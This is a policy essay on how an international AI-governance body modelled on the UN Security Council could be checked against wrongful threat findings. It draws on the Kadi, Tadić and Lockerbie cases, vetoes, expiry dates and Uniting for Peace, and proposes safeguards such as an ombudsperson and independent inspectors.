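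If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), which simplifies to p + 1. Restraint is better when p is above one ninth, about 11%. Inspections would not have to be perfect to give a government that much confidence. Katzke and Futerman also expect a project on this scale to be hard to hide, because it would need huge data centres.

The result depends on the payoffs. If a government valued winning the race alone at 12 instead of 2, racing would be worth 11p + 1, which is always more than 10p, so it would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. A leader who expects to keep control of the system and wants the military advantage may well value winning alone this highly.

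MIRI's drafters also expect governments to cooperate once they understand the danger. They reserve military action for governments that wrongly believe superintelligence would benefit them. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and well informed, so they say less about governments that make this mistake, though they acknowledge that malicious private groups might make strong verification necessary.

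A shared fear could therefore make attacks rarer, but states would still have to decide what to do about one that does not share it. Training methods are also becoming more efficient, so smaller countries and companies will be able to attempt what only the largest can afford today. As the number of possible developers grows, so does the chance that at least one will think the risk worth taking.

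## What keeps such a body from calling anything a threat?

The main restraint on such a body is the votes of its own members. International judges have said that the Security Council must act within the law, but none has overturned a Council decision that something is a threat. The most effective outside check came from a European court, which stopped the EU from carrying out a Council sanction against a man who had never had a hearing. The founders of an AI body could write stricter limits into its treaty, though some of those limits would make the body too slow to stop a real danger.

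### Does the Council enforce peace or law?

The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen gave the classic account of the Council's freedom in a 1950 commentary on the UN Charter. He thought the Council had complete discretion over what counted as a threat to the peace. In his view, its task under Chapter VII was to keep the peace, which may require something other than enforcing the law. The Council could therefore act against a state that had broken no rule, and it did not have to act against every state that had. He thought it could even impose a settlement that departed from the parties' existing rights.

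The Charter's wording supports him. Article 1 requires the UN to settle disputes "in conformity with the principles of justice and international law", but it does not apply that requirement to collective measures against threats. Several smaller countries tried to change this at the San Francisco conference and failed. The great powers did not want an aggressor to delay the response with legal arguments.

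Other lawyers start from Article 24, which requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles. States created the Council by treaty, so it has only the powers they gave it. This reading would rule out a finding made in bad faith, for example to ruin a commercial rival. But the purposes are very broad, and the first of them is to remove threats to the peace, so they do little to define a threat.

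Both readings would let the Council act on an epidemic or a dangerous AI agent. They differ over a finding that has no plausible connection with peace. Suppose nine members declared a small country's school tutoring software a threat, to please its competitors. On Kelsen's reading, a valid vote would settle the matter. On the other reading, the small country could call the finding void, but somebody would have to decide whether the country was right.

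### What the judges decided and avoided

The Charter gives nobody the job of checking what such a body calls a threat. Delegates at San Francisco rejected proposals to give the International Court of Justice (ICJ) final authority to interpret the Charter. Judges have nevertheless come close to reviewing such decisions in four well-known cases.

| Case | What the judges decided | What they left open |
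|---|---|---|
| *Certain Expenses* (ICJ, 1962) | The costs of two peacekeeping forces were expenses of the UN | When an action would fall outside the UN's purposes |
| *Namibia* (ICJ, 1971) | South Africa's presence in Namibia was illegal, and UN members had to treat it as illegal | What would follow if a Council resolution were unlawful |
| *Lockerbie* (ICJ, 1992 and 1998) | Libya could not have interim protection, but the Court could hear its case | Whether the sanctions on Libya were valid |
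| *Tadić* (Yugoslavia tribunal, 1995) | The Council had lawfully created the tribunal, and its discretion was wide but not unlimited | Where the limits of a "threat to the peace" lie |

*Certain Expenses* arose because the Soviet Union refused to pay for UN peacekeepers in the Middle East and the Congo, and France refused to pay for those in the Congo. The ICJ's judges reasoned that they should presume an action lawful if it seems appropriate for one of the UN's purposes, and that each UN organ must determine its own powers, at least initially. A state that objects to a finding therefore starts at a disadvantage. The opinion was advisory, and both countries continued to refuse to pay.

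In the Namibia case, the judges wrote that they "undoubtedly" had no power of judicial review over other UN bodies. They considered South Africa's objections anyway, because they could not explain the consequences of the resolutions without asking whether the resolutions were valid. They rejected the objections. The Council had not based its resolution on a finding of a threat to the peace, so the case does not show how the judges would have treated such a finding.

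Libya made the most direct challenge. In March 1992 it asked the ICJ to protect it from American and British pressure to hand over the two Lockerbie suspects, arguing that a 1971 treaty on aircraft sabotage let it try them at home. Three days after the hearings ended, the Council imposed its sanctions. The Court then refused interim protection by 11 votes to 5, because the Charter takes priority over other treaties and, at first sight, that priority extended to the new resolution. In 1998 the judges agreed to hear the case but put off ruling on the British and American argument that the Council had left them nothing to decide. The parties dropped the case in 2003, after Libya agreed to compensate the victims' families.

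Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes, argued that the Council had no power to create the court trying him, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). The trial judges would not consider this argument, but the appeal judges did, in the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995). They claimed no general power to review the Council's acts and examined the tribunal's legality only because a court has to establish its own jurisdiction. They added that the wider the Council's discretion, the less a court can review, but that the power to review does not disappear, particularly if an act manifestly contradicts the Charter's purposes and principles.

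The judges did not have to say what such a contradiction would look like, because fighting had begun in the former Yugoslavia long before the Council created the tribunal, and Tadić no longer disputed that the fighting was a threat to the peace. They also described a threat as "more of a political concept" than aggression, which suggests that they would have given the Council wide discretion. A finding that an unfinished AI system is a threat would be harder to review, since it would rest on a forecast rather than an existing war.

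A treaty could give judges a clearer role. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, settles disputes over the organization's founding treaty, and states can appeal its decisions to the ICJ. Four Arab governments that had closed their airspace to Qatar appealed in 2018 and lost two years later. If an appeal against an order to an AI developer took that long, a harmless developer could go out of business while the order stayed in force, or a dangerous project could be completed while it was suspended.

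### Yassin Kadi and the sanctions list

In October 2001 a Security Council committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people linked to al-Qaeda. Every UN member had to freeze his assets. The committee gave him no hearing and did not show him the evidence, and he could not challenge the Council in any court.

Kadi sued the EU instead, because an EU regulation had frozen his assets in Europe. A lower court dismissed his case in 2005, holding that it could test the Council's measures only against the most basic rules of international law. On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice overruled it and annulled the regulation as it applied to him. It found that the EU had violated his rights to defend himself, to have a court review the decision and to keep his property. The judges left the freeze in place for up to three months so the EU could correct its mistakes.

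The judges stressed that they were reviewing only the European regulation, not the UN Security Council's resolution. But in practice, EU governments now had a duty under the UN Charter to keep Kadi's assets frozen, while the EU's highest court forbade them to do so without a fair procedure. The EU sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and listed him again. In July 2013 the court found that no evidence supported the allegations against him.

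This pressure helped persuade the Council to create an Ombudsperson in December 2009. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, speaks to the person on the list and recommends whether to remove the name. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep the name or a member refers the case to the full Council. A single government can therefore no longer keep someone on the list just by objecting in the committee.

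By 2021 the Ombudsperson's office had completed 88 cases (United Nations, 2021). It had granted 65 requests, or about 74%, and removed 60 people and 28 organisations from the list. That is a high rate for names that fifteen governments had accepted, but it does not show that three-quarters of the list was wrong. People with weak cases may not apply, and the Ombudsperson considers whether a listing is justified now, not whether it was justified at the start. By 2024 the office had completed 108 cases (United Nations, 2024).

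Kadi's name came off the list in October 2012, eleven years after the committee added it. The office handles only the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list, so people on the Council's other lists cannot use it.

An AI body that could take away a company's chips or ban a scientist's work should have a similar office from its first day, because it would be unwise to rely on national courts to force it to create one later. Kadi's case had an effect because the Council needed European governments to carry out its sanctions. If the AI body needed only American and Chinese cooperation to act on a finding, there would be no European measure for European judges to annul.

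### Supermajorities and vetoes

A supermajority requirement stops a small group of governments from making a finding. The Security Council's requirement of nine votes out of fifteen can stop a resolution even without a veto. In March 2003 the United States and Britain gave up on a second resolution against Iraq, partly because they could not find nine votes. Lederer (2026) reports in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that a Russian draft on Western Sahara received only three votes on 30 October 2026, so the United States did not need its veto.

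On one reading, the fifteen-member council in the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website could make a finding with six votes. Requiring ten would be an easy improvement. It would protect any country with six reliable allies on the council, though a country with few allies would be no safer.

The veto gives much stronger protection, but only to five countries and those they choose to defend. Its supporters saw it as a way to keep the great powers in the UN and stop them from using the Council against one another. At the San Francisco conference, the American senator Tom Connally told the veto's opponents that they could go home and report that they had defeated it, but also that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026).

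The Security Council's permanent members had cast 320 vetoes by the end of 2025, including 155 by Russia and the Soviet Union and 94 by the United States. Vetoes have become more common, with 47 between 2015 and 2024 compared with 36 in the previous 25 years. Vetoes blocked seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. Members cast four vetoes in 2025, and in 2026 vetoes blocked at least three drafts, on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, the monitoring of sanctions on Iran, and Western Sahara.

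It is hard to find a recent veto that saved an innocent country from persecution. France and Britain last used their vetoes in December 1989, when they and the United States stopped the Security Council from condemning the American invasion of Panama. But the record may understate how much the veto protects countries, because governments rarely propose a finding that is certain to fail.

Russia has vetoed 18 Security Council drafts on Syria alone since 2011. Counts of vetoes leave out drafts that nobody put to a vote. Myanmar's delegate at the UN has complained that "de facto vetoes" paralyse the Council's work on his country, according to a UN meeting summary. In November 2024 the president of the General Assembly, Philemon Yang, said that inaction "has often become the norm, not the exception" (United Nations' *On Heels of Two Vetoes Cast in Security Council*).

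Those who consider paralysis a greater danger than abuse have a good case against the Council as it now works. But abuse might be rare there partly because the veto exists, so it would be risky to give an AI body no veto at all. A mistaken inspection does much less harm than a mistaken air strike, so a veto over force but not over inspections would address both dangers. Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any sign of accepting inspections it could not veto.

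A milder remedy is to exclude the accused government from the vote, as the Charter does for the peaceful settlement of disputes. Council members obeyed this rule eight times between 1946 and 1951, but one scholar found 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990. Argentina did obey it in 1960, when it did not vote on a resolution about Adolf Eichmann, a Nazi fugitive whom Israeli agents had abducted from its territory. The governments concerned usually say the rule does not apply to them, so an AI treaty would need to name someone, perhaps a judge, to decide when a government must abstain.

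### Expiry dates

Open-ended sanctions are as hard to repeal as Resolutions 1373 and 1540. In the 1990s several Security Council members wanted to ease the sanctions on Iraq, but the United States or Britain could veto any change.

An expiry date has the opposite problem when renewal can be vetoed. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed the American draft on Western Sahara, and the Council then rejected the Russian one. The UN's peacekeeping mission there lost its mandate the next day, after 35 years. Le Site Info's *Sahara marocain* (2026) reports the EU's complaint that the mission had to leave hurriedly, without a proper transition.

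The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran designed a way to restore UN sanctions that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany started this "snapback" process in August 2025.

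Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions returned, and they have obstructed them. They rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to monitor the sanctions. In September 2026 they vetoed the panel's renewal, although eleven Council members voted for it, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The committee in charge of the sanctions also had no chair, because Council members had not agreed on who should lead such committees that year.

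An AI body's findings should therefore expire after a few months unless a majority renews them, with no veto over renewal. The treaty should also fund the inspectors and set out how to appoint them, so that neither requires a vote each year. Otherwise, a government that cannot block a finding could still prevent its enforcement by blocking the inspectors' funding or appointment.

### Reasons and independent facts

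The Security Council does not have to explain its findings to the countries they affect. Its annual report is its "only clear obligation" to the General Assembly, according to Security Council Report's *Annual Report of the Security Council to the General Assembly* (2026). The Assembly was not due to discuss the report covering 2025 until June 2026, too late for anyone to contest a decision.

Published reasons help only if someone can check them against the evidence. Kadi eventually received reasons, but they helped him little until judges asked for the evidence. An AI body should have to identify the system it considers dangerous, the harm it expects and the evidence for that forecast. Members who voted against the finding should also be able to publish their reasons, so that the accused developer can use them in an appeal.

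It also helps if the people who establish the facts are independent of those who vote. Before the invasion of Iraq, UN inspectors told the Council that they had found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Their findings made it harder for the United States and Britain to win votes for their second resolution, but did not stop the war. Inspectors can deprive a government of the Council's approval, but this restrains only governments that care about having it.

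The veto of the Iran panel shows how easily a powerful member can also remove the investigators. The General Assembly has sometimes protected investigations from a veto by creating its own investigative bodies. In December 2016, while the Security Council was divided over Syria, the Assembly set up a mechanism to collect evidence of serious crimes there, which Russia could not veto. An AI treaty could similarly let the conference of all its members appoint the chief inspector, with no member holding a veto.

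### A vote by the wider membership

If the Council is deadlocked, the Assembly can use "Uniting for Peace", a resolution it adopted in November 1950, during the Korean War. The resolution allows the Assembly to meet within 24 hours and recommend collective measures, including force against a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Either nine Council members or a majority of the Assembly can call the session, and no veto applies. A recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes.

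The procedure had its greatest success in 1956, after Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal and Britain and France vetoed calls for a ceasefire. The Assembly demanded a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force to supervise it. American financial pressure on Britain probably did more than the vote to end the attack, but the force gave the invaders an acceptable way to withdraw.

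The Assembly has recommended force under this procedure only once, in Korea in 1951, and experts disagree about whether that recommendation added anything to what the Council had already decided. In *Certain Expenses*, the ICJ held that only the Council can order coercive action. The Council sent the war in Ukraine to the Assembly in February 2022, its first such referral in forty years. The Assembly later recommended a register of war damage, which the Council of Europe set up the following year.

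In April 2022 the Assembly also adopted a rule proposed by Liechtenstein. The Assembly's president must now call a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless the Assembly is already holding an emergency session on the subject. The country that cast the veto does not have to explain itself, but Security Council Report found that every such country had chosen to speak as of March 2026. The rule had led to debates 15 times before one on Western Sahara in November 2026, according to allAfrica's *L'Assemblée générale se réunit mardi pour discuter du recours au veto*.

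These debates can embarrass a government but not reverse its veto. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said in October that they "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action" (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). Vetoes became more frequent in the two years after the rule took effect. There might have been even more without it, but there is no sign in the numbers that it has been much of a deterrent.

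Uniting for Peace and the veto debates both address a Security Council that fails to act. They do little for a country harmed by a wrong finding, because the General Assembly cannot cancel the Council's decisions. An AI treaty could fix this by letting a conference of all members cancel a finding within, say, thirty days. Letting a group this large cancel findings would be safer than letting it make them, because countries without AI companies could not use it to start a case against a rival's industry, though they could help stop one.

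### Secret evidence, urgent cases and research

A government that discovers a hidden training run may refuse to reveal how it knows. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. He relied heavily on an informant known as Curveball, whom the other members had no opportunity to question and who later admitted that he had lied.

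In Kadi's second case, the European court suggested a compromise in which judges see the secret material and decide how much of it the accused may know. If a government will not show it to the judges, they must rely only on evidence that both they and the accused have seen. An AI body could give this job to a small panel of judges and technical experts with security clearance, none of them from the accusing or the accused country. Some evidence would also have to stay secret for safety reasons. If a test showed that a model could design a dangerous virus, publishing the results might help someone make it.

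Most of these checks take days or longer, but an AI agent can break into another company's systems in hours. The body would therefore need to make provisional findings, as NATO did after 11 September 2001. The ICTY judges called the UN Charter's provisional measures a "holding operation" and compared them to emergency police action. In a body that responds to AI threats, a duty officer could issue a provisional order, which would lapse after three days unless the council confirmed it.

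The judges in Kadi's case accepted that the authorities had to freeze his assets without warning, because he could otherwise have moved them, but objected that he had no fair chance to defend himself afterwards. The case also shows that emergency measures can last too long, since a supposedly preventive freeze lasted for more than a decade. MIRI's drafts at least put a thirty-day limit on some emergency changes.

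Research is harder to control fairly than computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes its research bans as narrow and relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. But a student who finds a cheaper way to train a translation model may also have found a cheaper way to train a dangerous one, and officials would have to decide which it was.

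Banning the publication of technical information can go badly even in a country with strong courts. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had used public sources. The ban failed to keep the idea secret. Six months later a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case. Still, the magazine could argue its case before a judge, and the order covered only one article. A scientist under an international research ban should have at least that much protection, including a ruling on whether the ban covers their work before anyone punishes them for it.

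### Could it help authoritarian governments?

A body that knows where the world's AI chips are, and can question the people who use them, could be useful to a government that wants to silence its critics. Such a government might accuse an exiled scientist or an opposition group of doing banned research and ask other countries to act.

Interpol circulates requests to find and arrest wanted people. Its constitution forbids it to take up political cases, but Russia, China and others have used such requests to pursue opponents abroad. Interpol has repeatedly refused Russia's requests concerning Bill Browder, an investor who campaigns against the Kremlin, but less famous people have had to clear their names after police detained them. A rule against political cases therefore needs somebody to check requests before they go out.

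MIRI accepts that its draft agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk" but thinks the present course is riskier. It warns that advanced AI could itself make mass surveillance, propaganda and repression much more effective and lead to "extreme concentrations of power". In an uncontrolled race, one company or government might gain that power with nobody able to restrain it, whereas under the agreement the United States and China would at least watch each other.

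This reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close, because no inspectorate could give a government as much power as such a system might, but it is weaker if superintelligence is far away. The drafters expect the halt could last for decades, and the monitoring would begin long before anyone knew whether it had been necessary. The agreement would also preserve access to existing AI, which is already good enough for extensive surveillance. The two powers would watch each other for forbidden training runs, but neither would have much reason to complain about how the other treated its own scientists.

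One option between a race and a worldwide halt is an agency that tracks large chip clusters and investigates incidents but has no say over research. Such an agency would give a dictator far less power to exploit. MIRI's drafters would object that it leaves the search for cheaper training methods unrestricted.
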